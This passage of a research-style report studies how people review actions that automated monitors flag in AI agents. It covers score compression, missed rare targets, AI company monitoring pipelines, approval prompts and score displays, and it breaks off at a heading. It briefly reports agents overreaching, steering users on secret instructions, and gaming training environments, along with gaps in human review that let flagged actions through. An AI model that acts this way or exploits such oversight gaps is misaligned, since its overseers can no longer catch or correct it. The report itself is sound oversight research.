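Guo and colleagues' framework measures how much these problems worsen decisions. It defines the reliance level as the share of disagreements between the person and the AI in which the person follows the AI. It then compares the person's results with those of two perfectly rational decision-makers. One chooses freely between the two opinions in each case, while the other must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.

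Suppose a reviewer and a monitor disagree about whether to stop 100 actions. Based on the record, the monitor is 90% likely to be right about 50 of them and 30% likely to be right about the other 50. The best policy is to follow the monitor on the first 50 and the reviewer on the other 50, which gives 45 + 35 = 80 correct decisions. Always following the monitor would give 60.

Now suppose the reviewer follows the monitor only 20 times. The best result is then 56, if all 20 cases are in the first group. If the reviewer picks the 20 at random, the expected result is 44. Of the 36 lost decisions, 24 come from following the monitor too rarely (reliance loss) and 12 from following it in the wrong cases (discrimination loss). The framework divides both figures by 20, the gap between the best policy and always following the monitor, so that researchers can compare experiments.

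A reviewer who compresses high scores but otherwise reasons well will mostly show reliance loss, because the warnings they act on will still be the strongest ones. Random error will mostly appear as discrimination loss.

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three earlier experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had people answer law-school admission questions with an AI's help, and suspected that explanations made people follow the AI too often. People did follow it too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. The main calculation exaggerates that loss because its ideal decision-maker has the benefit of hindsight, but a more conservative version led to the same conclusions.

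Lai and Tan had people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by also considering the participants' judgments. Telling people the AI's accuracy led to about the same reliance loss as showing them a heatmap of important words, but a smaller discrimination loss.

In the third experiment, Fogliato and colleagues asked people for both the probability that a defendant would be re-arrested and a yes-or-no prediction. No fixed rule connected the two answers, which is a reason to be cautious about using the threshold formula. People also did better at the probabilities than at the predictions. Correcting how reviewers read a score might therefore improve their estimates more than their decisions.

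### Looking for something rare

Reviewers also have to find the harmful step in a record, and people are bad at finding things that seldom appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of displays containing a target from 50% to 1%, and the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers.

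The most realistic test comes from Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists, where about 1% of cases had cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory session. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers. The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study, so the rarity of cancer in the clinic may not explain the whole difference in missed cancers.

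People may miss extremely rare targets even more often. In a baggage-screening game, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. So a reviewer who regularly catches agents deleting the wrong files could still miss an agent copying passwords, if that happens far less often.

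Most of the effect seems to come from people demanding more evidence before they report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the amount of evidence people required rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their ability to distinguish targets from other things didn't reliably change. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so 1.8 may be too high.

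Demanding more evidence of something rare is often sensible. If π is the base rate, the likelihood ratio that justifies stopping an action is

$$\text{likelihood ratio} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\times\frac{S}{M}$$

If a miss and a needless stop are equally bad, stopping is justified when the evidence favours harm by more than 1 to 1 at a base rate of 50%, or by more than 99 to 1 at a base rate of 1%. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless stop, about 2 to 1 is enough at the 1% base rate. A reviewer who adjusts for the base rate but ignores how much worse a miss is will demand evidence 50 times stronger than necessary. That reviewer may have the probabilities exactly right, so the mistake is neither compression nor base-rate neglect.

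Some misses have simpler causes that have little to do with misreading a risk score. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), people searching for rare targets answered faster, and many of their misses disappeared when they could correct their last response. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to lapses of attention.

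Asking more people doesn't necessarily reduce errors. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), Epping, Caplin and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them. Majority votes missed even more, and the miss rate rose with the number of voters. Voting reinforces mistakes that most people share, although it cancels out independent ones.

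### The base rate among flagged actions

Harm may not seem rare to reviewers of flagged actions. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses breast screening to explain how filtering changes a base rate. If 1% of women have cancer, and a mammogram detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, about 7% of women with a positive result have cancer.

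A monitor with the same accuracy, checking 10,000 actions of which 100 are harmful, would flag 80 harmful actions and 990 harmless ones. If a second, independent monitor of equal accuracy then checked the flagged actions, it would send 64 harmful actions and 99 harmless ones to the reviewer. Of the cases the reviewer sees, 39% would be harmful, compared with 1% of all actions.

If that experience sets the reviewer's pivot at 0.39, compression with β = 0.5 turns a score of 0.001 into 0.025. That is above the threshold of 0.0196, so the reviewer would needlessly stop ordinary actions when checking a random sample. A colleague who reviews only random samples might have a pivot near 0.01 and fail to stop some actions that should be stopped.

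In a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labeling platform, Epping and colleagues showed how much experience can affect people's judgments. In every group, 20% of the test images showed cancerous cells. The researchers varied only the images for which people learned the correct answer, of which either 20% or 50% were cancerous. People in the 20% groups missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells in the test images and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the others. In the 50% groups, misses fell and false alarms rose, even though cancer was no more common in the test images.

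Flagging actions by their score alone doesn't change how often actions with a given score are harmful, so the reviewer shouldn't adjust a calibrated score for either base rate. With two monitors, though, the first one's score may be out of date. If the first monitor gave an action 0.3 and the second monitor in the example then flagged it too, the probability that the action is harmful rises to 0.77. A reviewer who sees only the first score should treat the action as much more likely to be harmful than that score indicates.

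### When the monitor has the wrong base rate

Monitors can also learn a wrong estimate of how common each harm is. Von Felten and colleagues tested how this kind of error affects an AI's users. They asked 46 members of the public to decide from a list of symptoms whether imaginary patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, then showed them an AI's diagnosis and let them change their answer. Participants knew that colds were very common in Europe and dengue was very rare. Each person judged 60 cases with an AI trained on equal numbers of each disease and 60 with an AI whose training data was about 90% dengue. Each AI was right in exactly half of the cases shown.

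When participants' first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the AI's answer at an average rate of 0.55 with the balanced AI and 0.12 with the unbalanced one. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer at a rate of 0.58 with the balanced AI and 0.75 with the unbalanced one. So participants resisted bad advice from the unbalanced AI more often, but they also rejected most of its good advice.

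Its advice still influenced them. The balanced AI's advice lowered the odds of choosing dengue over a cold by about a fifth, while the unbalanced AI's advice raised them by more than half. The ratio between the two effects was 2.0. Over time, participants using the unbalanced AI also became more likely to choose dengue before seeing its advice.

The figure of 0.12 may exaggerate the participants' error, because many of the unbalanced AI's correct answers were probably dengue, a diagnosis participants had good reason to doubt in Europe. The AIs gave only a diagnosis, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have read a probability.

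If a company knows that its monitor learned from an unrepresentative mix of harmful and harmless actions, it can correct the scores before anyone sees them. Flores and colleagues describe a correction that replaces the old base rate with the new one, assuming that harmful cases look the same in both settings and so do harmless ones. For a monitor calibrated on data in which half the actions were harmful, moving to a base rate of 1% divides the odds by 99. A score of 0.9 becomes 0.083, which is still above a threshold of 0.0196 for stopping the action, but a score of 0.5 becomes 0.01, which is below it.

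## Human review of actions flagged in AI agents

Very few of the actions that monitors flag reach a person. People who review agents often see a command, a summary or a long list of steps, without a probability. They approve many actions that they had reason to stop, but score compression can't explain those mistakes when the reviewers saw no score.

### How many flags people read

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes how its staff check records of what Claude Code, its coding agent, has done. A language model examined a sample of employees' sessions and flagged about 10,000 items a week. Another model discarded common types of false alarms, and an automated tool summarised the rest. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

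By August, monitors were flagging far more transcripts, about 100,000 a week, and people were reading about 50. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research (2026), combined these figures from two Anthropic publications. Those 50 remained after a further automated filter, according to ai.rud.is in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The share of flags that someone read in full therefore fell from about 1 in 500 to 1 in 2,000, although the two sets of figures may not cover quite the same systems.

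On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, so people read between one in a million and one in two million of them. OpenAI's published figures imply that between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 of its internal coding sessions go to human review.

With numbers like these, the automated steps determine most outcomes. In February, Anthropic reported that its monitor caught 91% of 187 artificial records of subtle attacks, but Anthropic had not tested the next filter. If that filter had discarded half of what the monitor caught, fewer than half of the attacks would have reached a person in any form, and reviewers couldn't have recovered the rest by reading scores better. GovAI recommends that companies publish both the share of such planted attacks that reach human review and the share that reviewers then escalate.

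Human reviewers are also slow compared with agents. Anthropic's reviewers almost always read a transcript within a week of the session, and within a few days when a model is new. In one incident at OpenAI, the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. The reviewer may have doubted the warning, or someone may have been investigating or looking for a colleague with the authority to stop the run.

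A large incident could overwhelm the reviewers altogether. Pistillo and colleagues point out that 5,000 flags would take about two years to clear at 50 a week. (A company would presumably bring in more people, but they would be new to the job.)

### What reviewers have to go on

Users of coding agents often see only a bare command. Claude Code usually shows the user any command that isn't on a pre-approved list and waits for permission to run it. Anthropic considers this review weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. It thinks users probably become less careful because they almost never find anything malicious. Most Claude Code users also approve code changes and simple commands automatically.

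Even a careful user may not be able to tell what a command will do. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In one of their examples, an agent asks to run "cargo build", a routine command for compiling a program. If the project depends on a malicious package, the build can read the user's private login key and change their command-line settings, but the approval prompt looks the same as it would for a harmless build.

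In cases of real harm or demonstrated attacks where the researchers could tell what the user knew, 83% of users noticed immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% never did. The true share of unnoticed harm is probably higher, because people rarely report what they haven't noticed.

By Bayes' rule, a prompt that looks the same for harmless and malicious builds has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the user's estimate should stay at the base rate. If one build in 10,000 is malicious, the correct estimate is 0.0001. Unless missing an attack is about 10,000 times as bad as stopping a harmless build, a user who reads the evidence correctly can reasonably approve a build that turns out to be malicious.

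A monitor that could see which files the build would open might score the same command at 0.98. Compressing that score toward the middle would do a lot of damage, because nothing else on the screen would show the user the danger.

Specialist reviewers get more context, though not necessarily a score. In its account of its February process, Anthropic mentions summaries and transcripts but no probabilities. Anthropic wrote in a 2025 post on its Alignment Science Blog that it doesn't rely on classifiers alone to monitor how people use its models, because reducing each interaction to a single number makes it hard to spot activity that is harmful only in aggregate, such as a click farm. It also has a model summarise each interaction and then summarise the summaries.

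Unlike a number, a summary can explain why an action looks suspicious. But reviewers then depend on what the summarising model included, and have to estimate the probability of harm themselves. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic hasn't extensively tested either the summaries or the human review that follows them.

Other monitors give a severity grade, as in Apollo Research's tests, or a flag with no number. Neither gives reviewers a probability to compress. A reviewer who sees only a flag knows that something crossed a cut-off, but not by how much or how often such flags are right.

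### Approving an assistant's actions one by one

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) has the clearest numbers on approval prompts. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The assistant handled email and a calendar in the morning, an airport trip in the afternoon and follow-up tasks in the evening. The day's goals required 11 of the actions. The other seven were overreach, meaning actions beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

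In the ordinary approval condition, 34 participants had to allow or deny every action. They approved overreaching actions in 96 of 238 cases (40.3%). Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved, but gave no recommendation or risk score.

These participants weren't approving everything blindly. They let 94.1% of the required actions go ahead, so they were about ten times as likely to deny an overreaching action as a required one. Their approvals also depended on the action:

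| Overreaching action | Approved in the ordinary condition |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% |
| Read private messages | 35% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% |

Without the phone call, the approval rate falls to 32%. Many people would welcome that call, and some would want the insurance. Yan defines "overreach" by what the task required rather than what a participant might want, so some of these approvals were probably not mistakes about risk.

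Another 44 participants worked with an automated reviewer, a language model that had already let eight of the actions run and prompted the participant to review the other ten. Those ten included all seven overreaching actions but only three of the 11 required ones. A prompt was therefore evidence of overreach, multiplying the odds by 3.7 and raising the probability from 39% to 70%.

If participants had understood this, they should have denied actions more often than people who received a prompt for everything. Instead, they approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions, slightly more than in the ordinary condition. Of all the results on supervising agents, this one looks most like people under-responding to a monitor's warning. However, the participants probably didn't know how well the model had chosen, and a bare prompt isn't much like a warning.

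The remaining 35 participants set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

That figure leaves out people who had chosen "never", since they received no prompts in that category. Even counting all automatic blocks and approvals, 148 of the group's 245 overreaching actions (60%) went ahead. The comparison with the ordinary condition isn't fully randomized, because Yan recruited some extra people for this group alone, but the difference is large and both groups saw the same descriptions of the actions. Approval rates can evidently change a lot while the information about risk stays the same, so they are a poor measure of how risky people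 think an action is. Participants in all three conditions reported feeling highly in control.

### Checking an agent's steps

A longer record doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. Each study had only 12 participants, so the results are better evidence of how people go wrong than of how often they do.

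In the first study, employees of a large technology company supervised three tasks at once. The display showed the agent's plan, each action, a summary of each group of actions, and screenshots. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the person and agent together got the wrong result in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out the savings from an aquarium pass. In the failed pizza order, the participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the basket and believed it, but the basket held only two.

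Participants also changed their minds about what counted as a correct result while the agent was working. One noticed an error in the recipe task and decided it was acceptable. As with the travel insurance, someone who looked only at the final decision would have counted this as a missed error.

The second study compared three kinds of summary for finished tasks. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a list of the task's requirements. The researchers then built an interface that showed the requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it in the third study. Participants found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster than with the old display, but their overall accuracy hardly changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right.

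People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. This is a weak reason, because an agent can follow a reasonable process and still make a mistake at one step. When reviewers see a risk score, relying on this reason could also make their estimates look compressed. Suppose a monitor gives an action 0.98, and the record looks reasonable for 80% of harmless actions and 40% of harmful ones. If the score doesn't already take the record into account, a reasonable-looking record should halve the odds of harm, lowering the probability to 0.96. A reviewer who reads the score correctly but overestimates how strong the record is as evidence, and so divides the odds by ten, will answer 0.83.

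### Other explanations for the mistakes

#### Fatigue and inattention

Yan's results offer little support for fatigue, the most familiar explanation for careless approvals. People with the automated reviewer had ten prompts instead of 18 and spent about 12 seconds on each instead of 8, yet they approved no fewer overreaching actions. However, answering 18 prompts in a few minutes is very different from a working day with a coding agent. Inattention doesn't fit the results well either, since participants distinguished between a phone call and a public post.

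Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that sending more actions to a tired reviewer can make a system less safe. The argument rests on a simulation. In one version, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review until reliability reaches 20%. With 125 actions to judge, sending 64% of them to this reviewer lets 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending all of them lets 57% through.

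The simulation assumes the decline that produces its result, so it shows only what fatigue would do if it worked that way. No people took part, and the "reviewers" whose disagreements Turan measured were a language model playing three personalities. Turan recommends studying real reviewers next.

The rarity of harmful actions is a better-supported reason why reviewers miss them, and it fits Anthropic's account of why users approve commands with little scrutiny. But it can't explain Yan's results, because overreach made up more than a third of the actions in that study.

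#### Trusting the agent

People who review an AI agent's actions could trust either the monitor or the agent too much. Deferring to the monitor would lead them to stop too many actions, and deferring to the agent would lead them to approve too many. A reviewer who believes the agent's explanation over a risk score of 0.98 seems to be neglecting the monitor's output, but may be showing automation bias toward the agent.

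The participant who believed the pizza log is a small example. Pistillo and colleagues cite a larger one from Anthropic, a trial in which 86% of the time people chose the option that their AI agent had secret instructions to favour. Measuring how much of this was influence would require knowing how often people choose the same option without such an agent.

#### Dismissing warnings that were right

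Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) is the only report from an AI company of professionals rejecting correct warnings, and it concerns training environments rather than agents' actions. These environments are simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error, and some contain loopholes that reward the model for cheating. Automated monitors flagged suspect environments, and people decided what to do about them. In some cases, reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

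Compression could explain why reviewers dismissed correct flags, but other explanations fit equally well. By spring 2026 Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could vet them, so reviewers were short of time. Anthropic also expects to work on making the monitors more precise, which suggests that they raised many false alarms. If most flags are wrong, a reviewer who dismisses a correct one may have judged the odds properly and still been wrong. Anthropic doesn't report how many flags reviewers dismissed or how many of those were correct, so we can't tell whether reviewers were too sceptical. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, which should reduce these mistakes whatever caused them, but will also create more work on false alarms.

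### What EU law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, override it and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. The article doesn't mention automation neglect, but someone who compresses risk scores isn't interpreting them correctly.

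An internal coding agent would usually fall outside the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Act originally set a starting date of 2 August 2026 for systems on that list. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

### An experiment with calibrated scores

None of the studies of agents described here showed people a risk score, so none can measure compression directly. AI companies have let outsiders test their monitors by inserting harmful steps into agents' records, but Pistillo and colleagues, writing in November 2026, knew of no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag. OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

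A suitable experiment would need perhaps 50 people who already review agents, and records of actions that the researchers know to be harmful or harmless. It would also need scores that are calibrated at the top of the scale, and verifying this takes many cases. Among 200 actions scored 0.98, about four should be harmless, but chance could easily make it one or eight.

The researchers would want to vary the score while keeping the record the same. They could do this with two monitors, one that is given only the agent's commands and another that is also given the list of files that changed. Both monitors can be calibrated and still give the same action different scores, such as 0.80 and 0.98. The researchers would choose at random which score each reviewer saw and explain what information that monitor was given. Made-up scores wouldn't work, because they wouldn't be calibrated and reviewers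 would be right to discount them.

Reviewers should also interpret some scores without seeing the records. If one person reads 40 scores from 0.02 to 0.98, spaced evenly in log odds, and the readings are typically off by 2 log-odds units, the margin of error on that person's slope would be about 0.28. That is small enough to tell a slope of 0.5 from a slope of 1.

To find the pivot, the point toward which reviewers compress scores, researchers would give half of the reviewers a set in which 50% of actions are harmful and the other half a set in which 5% are, and tell each group its rate. With a slope of 0.5, reviewers who compress toward the middle of the scale would read a score of 0.98 as 0.875 in both groups. Reviewers who compress toward the base rate would read it as 0.875 in the 50% group and 0.62 in the 5% group.

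A few more variations would separate the remaining explanations:

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Compression | Answers are too moderate even when reviewers see only the score |
| Automation neglect | Reviewers read the score correctly on its own, but it changes their final answers too little |
| Missing information | Errors shrink when the record also shows what each command did |
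| Trust in the agent | Estimates for harmful actions rise when the researchers remove the agent's explanations |
| Fatigue | Answers get worse later in a randomly ordered queue |
| A different view of costs | Probabilities are right, but reviewers allow actions that the company would stop |

The full experiment would be expensive, mostly because someone has to establish what every action did. The part that uses only scores needs no records and, at 15 seconds a question, would take each reviewer ten minutes. If the slopes came out close to 1, a company could stop worrying about how its reviewers read the scores and look for other causes of the problem.

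## Ways of displaying the score

If reviewers do misread risk scores, the display is the easiest thing to change. A score of 0.98 could appear as a percentage, as the words "very likely harmful", as "98 in 100 actions like this one", as a red light, or as a different number chosen to offset the reviewer's error. Researchers have compared formats like these using climate reports, medical problems, loan applications and quizzes, though apparently not with people who review AI agents. Plain, calibrated numbers generally did best, though coarse categories did as well or better in some tasks. Exaggerated scores can raise accuracy in a short experiment, but they are hard to defend as a long-term solution.

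### Words and numbers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses fixed phrases for probabilities in its reports, such as "very likely" for a probability above 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked 223 volunteers to read sentences from the 2007 report and put numbers on the phrases. Their answers differed significantly from the official definitions, even when they had access to those definitions.

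*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) reports a similar study in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers took the IPCC's phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than intended. Printing the numerical range beside the phrase, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", brought their answers closer to the IPCC's definitions and helped them tell the phrases apart.

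This looks like compression with a pivot of 0.5, but some of it may be vocabulary. A reviewer who calls anything above 70% "very likely" in conversation can do the same with a report without misreading the probability. Either way, putting the score into words adds another step at which a reviewer can lose information. Words also cover wide ranges. Scores of 0.91 and 0.999 would both be "very likely harmful", although the odds of harm are about 10 to 1 for the first and 999 to 1 for the second. A company that wants words on the screen should print the score next to them.

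### Frequencies

Natural frequencies express probabilities as counts of cases, such as "8 of the 10 women with cancer test positive", instead of percentages. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995), Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave people problems like the mammogram example. People reasoned in line with Bayes' rule 16% of the time with standard probabilities and 46% of the time with natural frequencies. McDowell and Jacobs (2017) combined the results of 35 articles and found a smaller improvement, from about 4% correct to 24%.

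Counts help because they keep the base rate in view, so people don't have to factor it in themselves. A calibrated risk score already includes the base rate, so rewriting 0.98 as "98 in 100" doesn't save the reviewer any arithmetic. Counts might help more at the next step, when the reviewer adds evidence of their own. In the earlier example, a reasonable-looking record lowered the probability of harm from 0.98 to 0.96. Out of 1,000 actions scored 0.98, 392 harmful ones and 16 harmless ones would have such a record, which makes it obvious that harm is still very likely. But few companies would have the data to produce those counts.

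Counts can also change decisions without improving anyone's estimate. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a patient. When told that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, 41% refused, compared with 21% when told that similar patients had a 20% chance of doing so. The researchers attribute the difference to counts making people picture actual violent patients. If so, "98 in 100" might lead reviewers to stop more actions because the harm feels worse, not because they read the score more accurately.

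### Graded alarms

The coarsest display is a flag with no number. A graded alarm has several levels and gives a stronger warning when harm is more likely. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested graded alarms in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988). Participants did a tracking task while checking a set of numbers for a signal. An automated monitor warned them with colours or synthetic speech that varied with the likelihood of a signal. The graded warnings helped people divide their attention between the two tasks and didn't necessarily add to their mental load.

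A single-level alarm can make reviewers' judgments look badly compressed even if they reason perfectly. Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 actions, 800 scored 0.1 and 200 scored 0.9. If the scores are accurate probabilities of harm, 80 + 180 = 260 of the actions are harmful, so the alarm is right 26% of the time. Reviewers who see only the flag have no reason to think any action is more than 26% likely to be harmful, even those scored 0.9. An amber alarm for the first group and a red one for the second would let reviewers tell the two groups apart.

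### Two categories or three

Two recent experiments tested whether reviewers who see categories also need the exact score, and got different results.

In the second stage of the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues had each participant judge eight statements with the AI's full score and eight with a simplified version called Stoplight, which showed one of three numbers rather than a colour. It showed 0.24 for scores below 0.40, 0.57 for scores from 0.40 up to 0.68, and 0.81 for the rest. Each number was the average score in its band, so the display stayed calibrated. Participants were right 72.3% of the time with the full score and 72.5% with Stoplight, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.72). They were right 68.9% of the time without individual scores, so Stoplight kept all of the full score's benefit to accuracy. Participants spent about as long on each statement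 with Stoplight as with the full score and used outside sources about as often, so the simpler display didn't save them any work.

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) found in *Calibrated Coarsening* that a coarser display could work better than showing the full score. They recruited 149 loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each judged 50 real loan applications, ten with each of five displays, and earned 10 cents for every correct decision. One display had no AI information, and another showed the AI's probability that the applicant would repay on time. The other three showed only whether that probability was above a cut-off.

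| Display | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 68% |
| Full probability | 70% |
| Above or below 30% | 69% |
| Above or below 50% | 74% |
| Above or below 70% | 67% |

The specialists were right 4 percentage points more often with the 50% message than with the full probability, or about 3 points after the researchers allowed for differences between applications. They also made decisions about 7% faster. Even so, they would have done much better by always following the AI, which was right 82% of the time.

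#### How hiding information can help

The loan specialists gave too much weight to their own reading of the application. A two-way message counters this by making borderline scores look stronger than they are. Suppose a specialist starts from even odds and uses the radiologists' weights, 0.26 for the AI's evidence and 0.88 for the specialist's own opinion. The AI gives a 0.60 chance of repayment and the specialist thinks 0.40. Combining the two with these weights gives 0.44, so the specialist turns the applicant down. If the screen shows only "above 50%", and scores above 50% average 0.85, the same weights give 0.52 and the specialist approves the loan.

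The two-way message disadvantages applicants with very high scores. If the AI gives 0.95 and the specialist's own estimate is one in three, a specialist who sees the full score arrives at 0.54 and approves, while one who sees the two-way message arrives at 0.46 and refuses. The message improves overall accuracy only if the borderline decisions it corrects outnumber the clear ones it makes wrong.

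#### When each display works

The AI had every detail that the loan specialists saw, and their opinions didn't improve on its predictions. Their best policy was to follow it every time, and the message "above 50%" amounts to an instruction to do so. The fact-checkers could look things up, and were right 62% of the time when the AI's score was 0.50. The middle band of the three-way display showed them which statements were worth looking up, which a two-way message would have hidden.

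The shape of the fact-checkers' accuracy curve explains why three numbers were enough. Combining two scores replaces a person's accuracy at each score with their accuracy at the average of the two. If the curve is a straight line between the scores, overall accuracy stays the same. Combining them lowers accuracy if the curve sags and raises it if the curve bulges upward. The fact-checkers' curve was close to three straight pieces, so a display with one number for each piece lost almost no accuracy.

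This reasoning assumes that accuracy depends only on the probability the display conveys. Dreyfuss and Hoong point out that this assumption fails when the person and the AI rely on the same evidence, as in their experiment. Someone who sees "above 50%" can then partly work out the hidden score from their own reading of the case, so a curve measured with full scores may not predict what they will do.

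The best display also depends on the company's aim. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a two-way signal would have been best for their fact-checkers as well if the goal had been to get people to follow the AI rather than get the right answer.

A two-way message also needs the right cut-off. For loans it was 50%, because both kinds of mistake were equally bad, and the messages with cut-offs of 30% and 70% were no better than having no AI. If missing a harmful action is 50 times as bad as stopping a safe one, the right cut-off for an agent's action is about 0.02. A company that flags actions at 0.7 because it can't review more is already using a two-way message with a badly placed cut-off. Its reviewers can infer very little about whether an action is safe from the lack of a flag.

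Reviewers of flagged actions are probably more like the fact-checkers when they can ask colleagues or check permissions, and more like the loan specialists when they see only the record that the monitor has already read. A recommendation to stop or allow the action may well work better than a score for reviewers who see only that record. But if they add nothing to the monitor's assessment, it isn't clear why the company needs their judgment on those actions.

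### Exaggerated scores

A company could also change the score instead of hiding part of it. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tried this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* on four tasks: matching paintings to art periods, matching photographs to cities, spotting sarcasm in online comments and guessing people's income from census data. Participants answered 32 questions with two possible answers by moving a slider, saw the advice marked on the same scale, and could then move the slider again. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants.

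The researchers first collected answers from 246 people, who changed their response about half the time after seeing the advice. They used these data to fit a model with two steps. One small neural network predicts whether a person will respond to the advice at all, and another predicts how far they will move if they do. The researchers then looked for the distortion of the advice that would make the model's final answers most accurate. If *A* is the log odds of the original advice, the distorted version is

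$$\text{logit(shown)} = \text{sign}(A)\,(a|A| + c)$$

Here *a* stretches the scale and *c* adds a fixed amount of confidence in whichever direction the advice points. With *a* = 1 and *c* = 1, for example, even the weakest advice appears with 73% confidence. The best-fitting *c* was large, which suggests that people tended to ignore advice unless it was shown with reasonably high confidence.

The researchers tested the exaggeration on new participants, 50 for each task, who saw either the original advice or the exaggerated version. Exaggeration increased accuracy and confidence in the right answer on nearly all the tasks. In a second test in the UK, using only the paintings and the cities, people who saw exaggerated advice were 5.2 percentage points more accurate. Most of that improvement came from the paintings (8.5 points, against 1.7 for the cities). The combined US and UK improvement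 in accuracy is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009).

Some of this improvement may come from fixing errors in the advice rather than in people's judgment. Random error tends to make the average of many people's answers too moderate. The advice was roughly calibrated, with an average gap of about 7 points between confidence and accuracy, but some increase in its confidence could still be justified.

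#### Undoing compression exactly

If a company knew its reviewers' slope and pivot, it could work out the exaggeration directly by running the compression formula backwards:

$$\text{logit(shown)} = \text{logit(pivot)} + \frac{\text{logit(score)} - \text{logit(pivot)}}{\beta}$$

With β = 0.5 and a pivot of 0.5, the reviewer takes the square root of the odds, so the company has to square them first. A score of 0.80 has odds of 4 to 1. Squaring gives 16 to 1, so the screen must show 0.94 for the reviewer to read it as 0.80. The required number is very different if the pivot is the base rate:

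| True score | Shown, if the pivot is 0.5 | Shown, if the pivot is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.04 |
| 0.10 | 0.012 | 0.55 |
| 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.9994 |
| 0.98 | 0.9996 | 0.999996 |

A company that guessed the wrong pivot could badly mislead reviewers. For an action with a true score of 0.10, it might show 0.012 to a reviewer who needed to see 0.55. That reviewer, whose pivot is 0.01, would read the action as about 1% likely to be harmful. Even the right average slope would be wrong for many reviewers, because slopes vary so much. A reviewer who reads scores correctly would believe the false 0.94.

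#### Objections to exaggeration

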